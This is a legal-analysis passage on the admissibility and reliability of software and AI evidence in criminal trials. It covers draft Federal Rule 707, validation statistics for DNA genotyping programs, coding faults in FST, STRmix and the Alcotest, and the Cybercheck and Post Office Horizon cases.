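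An oath would not help here, because a machine cannot fear a perjury charge. Roth proposed other safeguards. Some apply long before trial, such as rules on how developers design and test software that may produce evidence. Others give the opposing party access to the machine before trial, including a chance to run it with different inputs and see its earlier outputs, much as lawyers get a witness's earlier statements. At trial, the opponent could question the people who programmed or operated the machine and show that its outputs were inconsistent. Judges could warn jurors about the machine's particular weaknesses, and the law could require corroboration for some kinds of evidence.

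Roth also argued that a machine can be a "witness" under the Sixth Amendment. On this view, the Constitution protects a meaningful chance to challenge the source of an accusation, and cross-examination is only the usual way to challenge a person. A full chance to test a program could therefore satisfy a defendant's right to confront it, even if no one questions it.

Some of these methods work better on machines than cross-examination does on people. An expert can rerun a DNA program on the same data with a different number of contributors and see how much the ratio changes, but nobody can make an eyewitness see a robbery again with the streetlight off. Anderson's defense had this kind of access to TrueAllele, so it had much of what Roth recommends even though it never saw the source code.

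The constitutional argument is harder to accept in full. If every machine that conveys information could be a witness, prosecutors might have to defend cameras, clocks and phone networks in every trial. Roth tried to limit this problem by separating machines whose output the jury has to trust from those it can use without trusting them. But many ordinary instruments are in the first group, and a court would still need to decide how much testing each one needed. Her proposals for pretrial access are more practical because they do not depend on calling the machine a witness.

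AI has also changed the problem since Roth wrote. Furman's report says the hearsay rule probably does not apply to an AI process, partly because the process cannot be cross-examined. That is true of a chromatograph, but a lawyer can question a language model at length. The questioning might usefully expose contradictions in the model's answers. It would not make the model's account of an earlier output trustworthy, since the answers are new outputs and the model faces no penalty if they are false.

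### Draft Rule 707

The draft federal rule on AI evidence addresses the narrower problem of a witness who presents a machine's conclusion but knows little or nothing about the machine. A police officer might enter a photograph into facial recognition software and tell the jury that the software matched it to the defendant. An expert who did this would have to satisfy Rule 702, but the officer is not giving an expert opinion, so it is unclear whether any reliability test applies. A certificate under Rule 902(13) could even allow the output into evidence without a live witness to authenticate it.

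The advisory committee agreed in November 2024 to draft a rule for "machine-generated evidence". Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave a program's conclusions about DNA samples as an example of what the rule might cover. The draft the committee published in August 2025 required machine-generated evidence to meet the four conditions of Rule 702 if a party offered it without an expert and the same conclusion from a person would be expert testimony. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

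It would not have changed the Anderson or Wakefield cases, because the prosecution had an expert in both. The drafters assumed that an expert and Rule 702 together provide adequate protection, as defenders of vouching do.

Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the February 2026 deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. The ACTL, an association of trial lawyers, endorsed it as a way to stop parties from using AI to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts. But many of the others thought the draft covered too much or might do harm:

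- **Scope.** "Machine-generated" could include emails and faxes. A second lawyers' association, AAJ (2026), doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently and as the committee intended, and pointed out that one of the committee's examples of a simple instrument, a mercury thermometer, does not generate anything by machine.
- **The incentive to drop experts.** NACDL (2026), which represents criminal defense lawyers, warned that a rule for evidence without experts would encourage prosecutors to save money by not hiring them.
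- **Borrowed standards.** The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony in January that Rule 702 was written for human experts and that machines need standards of their own.
- **Timing.** The Justice Department said the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already demand an expert. Federal public defenders replied that they were seeing such evidence in their cases.

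The defense lawyers' warning about incentives is the most serious. A prosecutor with a weak expert might prefer a printout that nobody can cross-examine, and the August text would have allowed this if the judge found the machine reliable. The objection about timing is weaker, because judges can hardly count the cases in which AI output reaches a jury unchallenged. Nicole Owens, a federal defender from Idaho, offered the committee a useful distinction. Software that copies the contents of a phone may need no expert, but an AI tool that infers the owner's key associates from those contents is doing an expert's work.

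### The May 2026 redraft

The committee considered three new versions on May 7, 2026. The first required an expert to establish that the AI was reliable. The third also required an expert at the trial, so that the jury could hear the cross-examination. Members preferred the second, a compromise. It applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, drops the exemption for simple instruments, and requires the party offering the evidence to give the other side reasonable notice. For the evidence to be admitted, an expert must "ordinarily" "explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, a judge may accept other proof.

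The committee's explanatory note suggests that the clause requires only that an expert explain why the system is generally reliable. This is much easier than explaining the output, which the clause seems to demand on first reading.

According to the note, an AI process can develop so that nobody can explain how it reached a result. A judge should then "in most cases" find that the party offering the evidence has not shown that the method is reliable. On its own, this would exclude most evidence from neural networks and come close to demanding that a system give its own reasons. But the same paragraph lets the party overcome "the problem of inexplicability" by having an expert show how the machine was trained and by proving, for example with validation studies, that its error rate is low.

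The exception could easily apply so often that the rule would exclude little. Any serious developer can describe how it trained a model and produce some tests, so the parties most likely to offer such evidence would also be the ones best able to use the exception. Judges would exclude the evidence "in most cases" only if they found most validation studies inadequate. The committee gives them some grounds for doing so. In its note, it asks whether the training data represents the relevant population, whether the tests resemble the case at hand, whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has enough information about how and why it works. A judge could be demanding on all of these questions, but a judge who did not take them seriously could admit an unexplained result based on the developer's own studies.

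The note compares an inexplicable machine with a human expert who relies on experience. The committee note to Rule 702 requires such an expert to explain how their experience leads to the conclusion and how they applied it to the facts. A customs officer might say that a suitcase looked suspicious because of its weight and a fresh line of glue, and a lawyer could challenge either detail. An account of how engineers trained a network is more like the officer's résumé, because it shows where the ability came from but not how it was applied to this suitcase. The error rate helps a judge decide how much to trust that training, but it doesn't supply the missing explanation.

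The passage also wrongly attributes the opacity to a machine that "has developed the ability to program itself". Ordinary training is enough to make a neural network opaque. A judge who took the phrase literally might think the problem affects only unusual systems, when it affects nearly all modern AI.

The redraft also would not guarantee that anyone could question the expert in front of the jury, because once the judge has found the AI reliable, the party can present its output at trial without an expert. Roth, who attended the meeting as a guest, understood the draft to mean that the expert need not always testify even before the judge, since courts sometimes accept affidavits at that stage. A signed statement would then replace live testimony, as the certificates did in *Melendez-Diaz*. The committee acknowledged in the note that the lack of cross-examination "is a concern". It suggested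 that opponents challenge the output with their own experts or with inconsistent results, and that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. The third version would have addressed the concern directly but made the rule nearly redundant, because Rule 702 already applies whenever an expert testifies.

### The stalled rule and a hearsay alternative

The committee agreed that such a large change would need a new round of public comment, but decided not to ask for one yet. Furman's report for the June 3 and 4 meeting of the committee's parent body recommended no action on Rule 707. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

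The committee wanted to hear from AI specialists and practicing lawyers first, and scheduled a small conference for October 15, 2026, according to Lexvisio (2026). LCJ, a business-side litigation group, proposed questions for the event in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, starting with whether the rule was necessary at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the rulemaking project amid disputes over the burden on litigators and the definition of AI.

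Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes to close the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. According to the summary in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he argues that a witness generally may not tell a jury what another person told them, but no rule clearly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. Under his proposal, AI statements would be inadmissible unless they fell under an exception, as human hearsay is.

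This proposal would deal well with the officer and ChatGPT, and courts already know how to apply the hearsay rule. The rule's exceptions might fit AI less well, since several rest on ideas about people, such as the belief that someone in shock has no time to invent a story. The proposal also would not make AI easier to question when an expert presents its output. Bellin thinks the existing rules handle that situation because they require experts to show that their AI tools are reliable.

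## Whether validation tests catch the errors that inspection finds

An expert who vouches for a forensic program usually relies on its validation studies, while opponents who ask for the source code suspect that such studies can miss serious faults. We can settle part of this dispute by calculating how low an error rate a given number of tests can establish. Past cases help with the rest, because outsiders have read the code of several forensic systems that had already passed their tests.

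### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a program has the same small probability p of a serious error in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that N trials produce no error at all is (1 − p)^N. After N clean trials, a statistician can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

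(1 − p)^N = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So N × p is about 3, or

p ≈ 3 / N

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a laboratory with 300 error-free trials can claim an error rate below about 1%, and one with 3,000 can claim a rate below about 0.1%.

In Anderson's case, Perlin put the chance of a false match as strong as the one on the gun at about one in 146 trillion. By the rule of three, he would have needed about 438 trillion trials without an error to establish that by testing. No forensic program has come close to that number. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, testified in Caneiro's case that his team had made more than nine billion comparisons between DNA mixtures and people whose DNA was not in them. Even if none had produced a false match, that would only put the error rate below about one in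 three billion.

Such totals also exaggerate the number of independent trials. Caneiro's prosecutors, in their brief to the Superior Court of New Jersey, relied on a STRmix study that pooled results from 31 laboratories. It included over 28 million false-donor comparisons but only 2,825 mixtures, so each mixture was used in about 10,000 comparisons. If a program misinterprets a mixture, the mistake affects every comparison with that mixture. The relevant number of trials for such mistakes is therefore 2,825, and even if the study had found none, that would only show that they occur in fewer than about one in 940 mixtures.

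Developers can estimate much rarer errors without running trillions of trials. Several STRmix studies listed in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* used either very large numbers of non-donors or importance sampling. In importance sampling, researchers deliberately test the rare profiles that would score high, then correct for overrepresenting them. The correction depends on assumptions about how common those profiles are, so the resulting estimate is only partly measured.

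A clean record also covers only samples like those in the test. In 2025, a Minnesota judge excluded testimony about what the laboratory had called a five-person mixture because the laboratory's interpretation went beyond anything it had validated, according to Forensic Resources' *State v. Porter Memorandum and Order* (2025).

### Where one in 146 trillion comes from

Perlin's figure came from his statistical model. Calculations like his rest on a useful property of likelihood ratios. Call a ratio well calibrated if it really equals the probability of the evidence under H1 divided by its probability under H2. Any evidence that produces a ratio of x or more is then at least x times less probable under H2 than under H1. Adding up the probabilities of all such evidence gives

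Pr(LR ≥ x | H2) ≤ Pr(LR ≥ x | H1) / x ≤ 1 / x

The last step holds because no probability exceeds 1. So if the program is well calibrated, a non-contributor will score a million or more at most one time in a million. For Anderson's ratio of 11.5 trillion, the limit is one in 11.5 trillion. Perlin's estimate was about a thirteenth of that.

*Transforming "inconclusive" results into informative DNA evidence* (Perlin, Legler and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides from Cybergenetics, shows how the company can get such numbers without testing anyone. One chart plots a million ratios, calculated by comparing 100 genotypes with 10,000 reference profiles. The "exact" version also uses 100 genotypes, but no reference profiles or ratio calculations. It can calculate probabilities far too small for any experiment to measure, but it assumes that the program inferred the genotypes correctly.

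A small example shows what can go wrong. Recall the ambiguous sample in which the program gave genotype A,B a weight of 0.8 and genotype A,C a weight of 0.2. Among strangers, 4% have A,B, 6% have A,C, and everyone else scores zero. Now suppose that a coding error swaps the two weights:

| | Ratio with the correct weights | Ratio with the weights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect with A,B (4% of strangers) | 18.2 | 3.6 |
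| Suspect with A,C (6% of strangers) | 4.5 | 14.3 |
| Anyone else (90% of strangers) | 0 | 0 |
| **Average over all strangers** | **1** | **1** |

An average of 1 guarantees the 1/x limit for strangers, because if more than one stranger in x scored x or higher, the average would be above 1. The faulty program therefore still satisfies the limit, and the same number of strangers get a ratio above 1 as before. A test that counted false positives among random people would not detect the fault, even though the program has tripled the evidence against a suspect with A,C.

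Only a test with real contributors would expose the error. If the original weights were right, about 27% of the people who leave such samples have A,C, compared with 6% of strangers, which is a ratio of 4.5, not 14.3. A calibration study makes this comparison on a large scale. For example, it checks whether ratios of about 100 turn up 100 times as often among known contributors as among non-contributors.

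The 0.005% false-positive rate in Anderson's case would not reveal such an error either, because the Virginia study by Perlin and colleagues measured it on random profiles. A program that gave high probability to the wrong genotype would still have a low false-positive rate, because a random stranger is unlikely to have that genotype. The low rate is good evidence that TrueAllele seldom implicates people chosen at random, but much weaker evidence about whether a ratio in the trillions should have been in the millions. Studies on laboratory mixtures are better evidence on that point, and they made up four of the seven peer-reviewed TrueAllele studies that the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, reviewed in Pickett's case.

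The limit can fail if a program is badly calibrated. If every ratio is k times too large, the limit rises from 1/x to k/x. If the ratios were all a million times too high, a reported ratio of 11.5 trillion would still be strong evidence, but a non-contributor could score that high as often as once in 11.5 million times. The limit also applies only to the people H2 describes and, like the Virginia error rate, does not cover laboratory mistakes.

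In a 2017 addendum to its forensic science report, PCAST, the presidential advisory council, wrote that Mark Perlin had claimed it was "mathematically impossible" for his DNA software's approach to implicate the wrong person. The council rejected this claim and told judges to look for tests on known samples like the one in the case. Perlin denies making the claim, but Buckleton, who attended the meeting in question, wrote to him that he remembered it as the council did. William Thompson, a critic of some uses of DNA software, describes the dispute in *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023). Whatever Perlin said, the council was right to ask for tests, because the mathematics protects an innocent person only if the program and its inputs satisfy the assumptions.

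### The hidden function in New York's program

The New York City medical examiner's office wrote its own probabilistic genotyping program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of prosecutions. The office resisted disclosing the code until a federal judge refused to cancel a subpoena for it. Nathaniel Adams then examined the code for the defense. In 2017 the court unsealed the code at ProPublica's request.

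A function in FST's code added up certain allele frequencies at each locus and, if they came to more than 0.97, removed the entire locus from the calculation without notifying the analyst. The Appellate Division recounted in the Pickett ruling that reviewers found no sign in FST's publications or validation materials that anyone had intended this.

The effect on a case depends on which locus is dropped. Suppose three loci have ratios of 10, 10 and 0.1, which multiply to 10. Dropping the third, which is evidence against the suspect's having contributed, raises the ratio to 100. The New Jersey judges wrote that the function made FST overestimate the likelihood of guilt, but they gave no figures, and dropping a locus that favored the prosecution would have made the ratio too low.

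None of the several validation studies of FST had revealed the function. The judges cited a law review article by Steven Bellovin and colleagues that suggests the office added it after a validation study. If so, that study had tested a different program from the one analysts used on suspects. But a new study of the same type might have missed the function too. With one locus dropped, most contributors would still get high ratios and most strangers low ones, so the program would appear to work. Anyone who recalculated a result locus by locus would have seen that one was missing.

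The medical examiner's office produced the code and later announced that it would phase out FST. The timing does not prove that the hidden function was the reason. Courts were also losing confidence in the program. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that a judge should have examined whether scientists with no professional stake in FST accepted it, instead of relying on earlier rulings. New Jersey prosecutors had used results from the New York laboratory in *State v. Rochat* (2022). The Appellate Division ordered a new trial because the state had not shown that scientists generally accepted FST or the laboratory's technique for testing very small amounts of DNA.

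### The third breath sample

The Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by Draeger, had a fault that ordinary use would seldom reveal. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court considered whether prosecutors could use its readings to convict people of drunk driving. The court had ordered Draeger to let independent experts review the source code, and the experts found errors. A defense lawyers' association later told the judges in *Pickett* that two of these errors had affected how prosecutors used Alcotest results.

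One error appeared only when the Alcotest needed a third breath sample, which it requests if a driver's first two readings are too far apart. The program had not set aside enough memory for the extra readings, so it could report the wrong alcohol level. Someone could have checked the device against a known alcohol solution every day without encountering the problem. A tester who learned from the code that the program treated a third sample differently could have found it in an afternoon.

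The court required a correction but found the Alcotest generally reliable and allowed its results under certain conditions, and the police kept using it. A decade later, New Jersey courts had to reconsider thousands of its readings because of false calibration records, not because of the code.

Heimdahl and Matthews told the Pickett judges that reviewers had found thousands of faults in the code of breath testers. Such a total is hard to interpret because a reviewer may count a badly named variable and a wrong alcohol reading as one fault each, and only the second matters to a driver. The useful result in *Chun* was a specific error whose effect the court could understand and correct.

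### Coding faults in STRmix

The Pickett judges also relied on STRmix, but their account of it is inconsistent. They first wrote that STRmix's developers had been forced to reveal the code in 2015 and that analysts then discovered errors. Later they wrote that independent analysts who reviewed the code had uncovered false results in sixty cases. But they also conceded that testing had revealed the errors before anyone found them by reading the code.

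STRmix's developers published a rebuttal two weeks after the ruling. The sixty cases came from a newspaper article about Queensland, Australia, where laboratory analysts had noticed the fault while using the program. Queensland's laboratory amended 24 statements, all before the cases reached court. The ratio changed slightly in some of them. In others it did not change, partly because Australian laboratories reported any ratio above 100 billion as 100 billion. In the murder case that the newspaper featured, the old and new ratios appeared identical, as the Pickett judges noted in a footnote.

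The developers then gave a history of all 14 faults they knew of in released versions of STRmix. Users found five and the developers found nine. They found three of the faults by noticing a strange result, and the other 11 by recalculating the program's intermediate results separately and comparing the two. According to the developers, nobody had found any of the faults by reading the code, and none had affected a conviction.

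This is a strong answer to the claim that only code review could have found these errors, but a weaker defense of validation studies. The Queensland fault had been in the program since 2012, so laboratories had validated STRmix and used it in casework for almost three years before anyone noticed. A review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found that the fault had occurred in 22, or roughly one in 900. A laboratory that validated the program on 300 similar samples would have had about a 72% chance of not triggering the fault. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 2,700 samples to be 95% sure of triggering it at least once.

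Even then, the laboratory might not have noticed. A validation study usually tests whether the program can tell if a person's DNA is in the mixture, and the program still gets that right if a fault changes the contributor's ratio from 900 billion to 700 billion. Recalculation works better because it checks the number itself. But the tester must be able to see the intermediate results and know the formulas that should have produced them, so recalculation is closer to inspection than the word "testing" suggests.

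The rebuttal also contains some evidence against code review. Outside experts had inspected STRmix's code three times by 2021 and reported no faults that affected the program's performance, although the developers now know that some of the faults were present during those inspections. Adams's findings are less clear. The Pickett judges quoted a Washington State ruling that he had identified issues that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". The developers replied that Adams had not testified to this, and had agreed only that he learned important things from the code that he could not have learned elsewhere.

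STRmix continued to spread, and by November 2024, 89 American laboratory systems used it in casework. By the time of Caneiro's hearing, 15 coding faults were known. Judge Lemieux asked Buckleton whether any of them had implicated someone who should not have been included, and Buckleton replied that he had no evidence of a large false inclusion. He has an obvious interest in that answer, but the defense offered no counterexample.

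### Two programs and one plastic bag

A program can also produce a questionable number even when its code has no errors. In a federal drug case in California, a laboratory tested a plastic bag for DNA at the defendant's request, and both STRmix and TrueAllele analyzed the result. STRmix calculated that the evidence was 24 times more probable if the defendant's DNA was not on the bag than if it was. TrueAllele's figure was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, compared the two calculations locus by locus to see why they differed.

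Thompson had advised the prosecution, which wanted to keep this evidence out. The judge held a hearing but never ruled. The prosecutor dropped the more serious charge, and the defendant accepted a plea agreement in March 2023.

Thompson identified several causes. The programs used different statistical models and estimated different proportions of DNA from each contributor. The laboratory had set STRmix to ignore peaks below 40 units of fluorescence, while TrueAllele used much fainter ones. TrueAllele also assigned ratios at some loci by a procedure Thompson called ad hoc. He concluded that such results depend on "a lattice of contestable assumptions", and that laboratories should test programs on known samples that closely resemble the evidence.

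Developers of both programs replied that the main cause was the difference in data. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in *Commentary on*, pointed out that TrueAllele had used 210 peaks and STRmix only 24. They reran STRmix at several thresholds. They also denied that the disputed procedure was ad hoc and said that a validation study supported it. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2024), whose authors include Buckleton, replied for STRmix. In an earlier version of their letter, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023), they reported a rerun of their own:

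| Program and source of the result | Lowest peak used | Number of peaks | Times more probable if the man did not contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix, as reported in the case | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| STRmix, rerun by Kalafut and colleagues | 25 | Not stated | About 125,000 |
| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
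| STRmix, rerun by Perlin and colleagues | 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |
| TrueAllele, as reported in the case | No fixed threshold | 210 | 1.2 million to 16.7 million |

The reruns are convincing evidence that the threshold caused most of the difference. STRmix's ratio fell when the threshold went from 20 to 10, so the reruns do not support the suggestion by Perlin and his co-authors that more data always produces a stronger result. They also do not show which number was best, because faint peaks may be real DNA or instrument noise, and nobody knows which of them were real on this bag.

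The assumed number of contributors mattered just as much. Thompson thought the analyst should have checked how the result changed with three contributors instead of two. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person. When they assumed one anyway, at a threshold of 25, the figure fell from about 125,000 to 20. At a threshold of 10, it fell to 4, which would have made the DNA evidence almost worthless to the defendant.

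Thompson recommends reporting such differences to the court. Kalafut and colleagues object that analysts who try several settings may be tempted to choose the result they like, so laboratories should fix their threshold in advance. They also borrow an analogy about two weather forecasters who disagree. Nobody can tell whom to believe from the disagreement alone, but they might be able to from the forecasters' records over the last thousand days. This is a good argument for calibration studies, but not for keeping the range from a jury. A juror who hears only "24" or only "1.2 million" will assume that the number depends only on the evidence, when it also depends on a choice the laboratory made years earlier.

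Neither kind of check would have flagged this disagreement as an error. Someone reading the code would have found that both programs did what their designers intended, and a validation study would have marked both as correct if the man had not touched the bag. Programs often agree much more closely. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix usually give results within a factor of ten of each other on mixtures. The agreement between TrueAllele and five other programs in Anderson's case is reassuring about coding errors, since six sets of programmers are unlikely to make the same one, but less so about any assumptions that all six programs share.

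### Whether testing by users is enough

The 2016 PCAST report accepted only a limited range of results. It found that published evidence supported some programs for three-person mixtures if each person had contributed at least 20% of the DNA and the sample was large enough. To extend that range, the council wanted further studies by, or at least including, research groups with no connection to the developers and no stake in the outcome.

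Caneiro's prosecutors argued that the laboratories using STRmix had already done this work. Each laboratory validates the program on its own samples before using it in casework, so 89 laboratories had tested it independently. In the pooled study, 2,293 of the 2,825 mixtures had at least one contributor below PCAST's 20% mark. Buckleton asked PCAST to acknowledge that the range had grown, but got no reply. STRmix's developers and scientists from the participating laboratories wrote the study. The prosecutors answered "If not them, then who?" to critics who wanted outsiders to do such studies.

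Keith Inman, an expert for the defense, estimated that the New Jersey State Police had spent thousands of hours on their validation. He could not finish assessing that laboratory's data, and he thought Bode's would take him another six to eight months. Few academics would volunteer for this, but outsiders have done some of the work. In a 2024 study that did not involve STRmix's developers, Boodoosingh and colleagues analyzed mixtures from one laboratory with settings from another. The likelihood ratios changed, but among those above 50, fewer than 0.05% would have led to a different or misleading conclusion.

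Users found five of STRmix's fourteen faults. A laboratory works with its own instruments and has a reason to care about mistakes that could embarrass it in court. But tests by 89 laboratories running the same program are not independent checks of its code, because every laboratory's copy has the same faults. If their studies test only whether the program separates contributors from non-contributors, they may all miss the same wrong number. A laboratory that has spent years adopting a program also has a stake in the outcome, although a smaller one than the developer's.

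With public data, outsiders could run the same mixtures through a different program, check whether the ratios were well calibrated, or see whether the errors clustered in one type of sample. NIST's reviewers found that the public data was insufficient for an "external and independent assessment". They kept that finding in the final version of December 2024, but removed the 2021 draft's warning about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. Bove noted both facts in the Anderson opinion. In 2024, a Ninth Circuit panel had relied heavily on the draft in a case where the trial judge admitted STRmix evidence without a hearing. Bove was not persuaded, and wrote that reliability under Daubert had never depended on additional external review.

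That reading of the rule is defensible, but it leaves the defendant in a difficult position. The amount of labor the prosecutors described is a reason to publish the results, since the laboratories have already done most of that work. Without the data, a defendant with an unusual mixture can ask whether the laboratory tested anything similar and how the program performed, but has to trust the answer unless a judge orders the laboratory to hand over its records.

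## Three cases in which the person vouching was wrong

When a defendant cannot get the records behind a result, the court has to rely on what the signer says about them. Signers in Ohio, England and New Jersey have given courts assurances that turned out to be false or seriously incomplete. Only the Ohio case involved a product its maker described as AI. The English case involved accounting software, and the New Jersey case involved a breath tester.

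### Cybercheck

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold American police a tool called Cybercheck, which was supposed to work out where a suspect had been at the time of a crime from public information alone. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, told several courts that phone apps constantly try to connect to nearby wireless networks, which have physical locations. He said Cybercheck gathered a person's email addresses, social media accounts and other identifiers into a "cyber profile" and then looked for networks that the profile had touched. Mosher told one jury that this could place a person to within about 25 meters, according to the Ohio Court of Appeals in *State v. Mahdi* (2023).

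According to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024), Mosher testified in November 2022 that Cybercheck had run about 2,900 searches for suspects' locations since January 2021 and had been wrong once. But he gave accuracy figures for individual results such as 93.13%, 97.25% and 98.2%. At those rates, 2,900 searches should have produced roughly 50 to 200 errors rather than one. The percentages may have measured something else, but Mosher also testified that Cybercheck kept no record of how it calculated them.

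Mosher also vouched for himself. In April 2023, he told a Colorado judge that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases about child sexual abuse images. A defense investigator contacted the Canadian authorities, who said he had testified in neither. One defendant, a relative of Mosher's, had pleaded guilty on the first day of trial, and the other man was never charged. Two months after the Colorado hearing, Mosher said under oath in Ohio that he had testified 13 times. NBC News described these claims, most of them from a defense filing, in a May 2024 report archived in the AI Incident Database. He had also told two courts that his software had not been peer-reviewed and a third that the University of Saskatchewan had peer-reviewed it. The university said it had done research under a contract with the company, but that the work was never peer-reviewed. An Ohio prosecutor thought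 the allegations arose from something "lost in translation", and the company later gave the same explanation for the Canadian cases.

Mosher had a financial interest in the answers he gave. His company's contracts and proposals ranged from $11,000 to $35,000, and the police in Akron, Ohio, agreed to pay $25,000 for a package that included 50 cases. The company also ran cases for free to win customers, much as Cybergenetics offered the Pennsylvania police a free first analysis in Anderson's case.

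Two Akron juries heard Mosher's testimony and convicted the defendants of murder. In one case, Mosher placed Salah Mahdi's phone near a barbershop shortly before someone shot a police informant there. In the other, he placed Adarus Black at the intersection where someone in a passing car had shot an 18-year-old woman. Neither defense lawyer asked for a Daubert hearing. The Ohio Court of Appeals upheld both convictions because of the other evidence. Mahdi's own phone records had put him near the barbershop, and a surviving victim had picked out his photograph. The evidence against Black was thinner. Witnesses had seen him leave a party with the driver and return with him, and Black had then spent 19 months on the run, but nobody had seen him in the car. In *State v. Black* (2024), the court assumed without deciding that Mosher's testimony was improper and held that it had not changed the outcome.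 Neither appeal settled whether Cybercheck works.

A typing error exposed the tool's problems. On August 2, 2020, two men in Akron shot and killed a 20-month-old boy in a car. Police suspected Phillip Mendoza, but warrants for his phone location data and for Google's records did not place him there. Two years later, Cybercheck produced a report that did, with a stated accuracy of 93.13%. Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, noticed that the report was for August 20, not August 2. A police employee had apparently entered the wrong date. The company then supplied a second report with the right date but everything else identical, including the time of day, the networks and the accuracy figure. It stood by both reports and said it was not unusual for a profile to appear at the same place on a different date.

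Nobody could check either report against its sources, because Cybercheck did not keep them. Mosher said the data was too large to store and that a skilled investigator could find the same information independently. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, where Mosher had taken courses, reviewed the reports with colleagues for Wired and disagreed. To learn when a phone contacted a particular network, an investigator would have to intercept the signal or get access to the device or the network's logs, none of which is public.

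Defense lawyers in other Akron cases asked for the software. In June 2023, a judge ordered prosecutors to give it to Javion Rankin, whom they had charged with murder. They replied that they did not have it and could not get it, and the judge excluded the evidence. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *State v. Rankin* (September 2024) because the trial judge had tried to replicate the Cybercheck report with Google searches, and judges may not investigate the facts themselves. A week earlier, in *State v. Carr* (2024), the same court had reversed a similar order in the case of two brothers, Demetrius and Demonte Carr. Mosher had said he would not "blindly send" his algorithms to the defense even under a protective order, though in another case he had offered to show them to experts in person. The court thought the judge should have tried something milder than exclusion first,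 such as a postponement, a subpoena to Mosher or a Daubert hearing.

Both rulings reasonably apply Ohio's disclosure rules, but they show how a private signer can frustrate those rules. The prosecutors could truthfully say they had disclosed everything they had, while their own witness had the rest. The appeals court noticed this problem in the Carr case. It said a company that sells only to law enforcement agencies arguably acts for the state, in which case its software might count as available to prosecutors, but the court left the question open.

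Cybercheck's customers had meanwhile gathered their own evidence. Ohio's state investigators served a warrant on an email provider for an account that Cybercheck had linked to a suspect, and the provider replied that the account had never existed. A detective in Colorado visited a house where Cybercheck had located a router, but the resident, who had lived there for more than 20 years, had never had a router by that name. The tool did sometimes produce a good lead. It placed a missing Illinois girl and her mother in Oregon, and police later learned that they had lived there. But the sergeant on that case could not use the report to get a search warrant because it came with no supporting evidence.

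Prosecutors mostly withdrew Cybercheck reports before a judge could rule on them. In Mendoza's case, they dropped the report two days before the Daubert hearing, and he later pleaded guilty. The only Daubert hearing on Cybercheck that Wired could find took place in Texas in January 2024, and the prosecutor withdrew the evidence halfway through, before the defense could cross-examine Mosher. The printer that had supposedly detected the suspect's phone had disappeared. The prosecutor told Wired she was glad she had not needed the report to win.

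The Summit County Sheriff's Office confirmed in October 2024 that it was investigating whether Mosher had lied under oath, but gave no details. In New York, state police relied partly on Cybercheck in 2023 when they charged Edward Holley with murdering his former girlfriend, Megan McDonald, twenty years earlier. Gomez (2024) reported in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* that they already knew local prosecutors had doubts about the tool. The special prosecutor later said she had not relied on it. The prosecution did use TrueAllele, which the judge admitted without a hearing, according to Cybergenetics' *New York v Edward Holley*. The first jury could not agree in April 2025, and the second acquitted Holley on March 18, 2026. Nandy (2026) reported in *Not guilty verdict* that jurors found "a lot of holes" in the case. They did not give Cybercheck as a reason,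 but the police had used it to justify the arrest that led to both trials.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI. Programmers wrote its rules, and an engineer with the right logs could trace a mistake to its cause. The British Post Office began installing it in 1999, and the company that built and maintained it became part of Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them liable for losses. If Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office could demand the money or pursue a prosecution. It often prosecuted these cases itself, so it was the supposed victim, investigator and prosecutor.

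English law made this easier just as Horizon reached the branches. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, usually with a signed certificate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, concluded that the requirement was burdensome and achieved little, partly because the signer often could not know whether the software had a fault. Parliament repealed it, and from 2000 the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence to the contrary.

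The Law Commission was right about the certificates, since a signature means little if the signer cannot detect an error. But the presumption removed the certificate requirement and left the defendant to find the first sign of a fault. Fujitsu had the records of Horizon's known errors, and the subpostmasters did not know what was in them.

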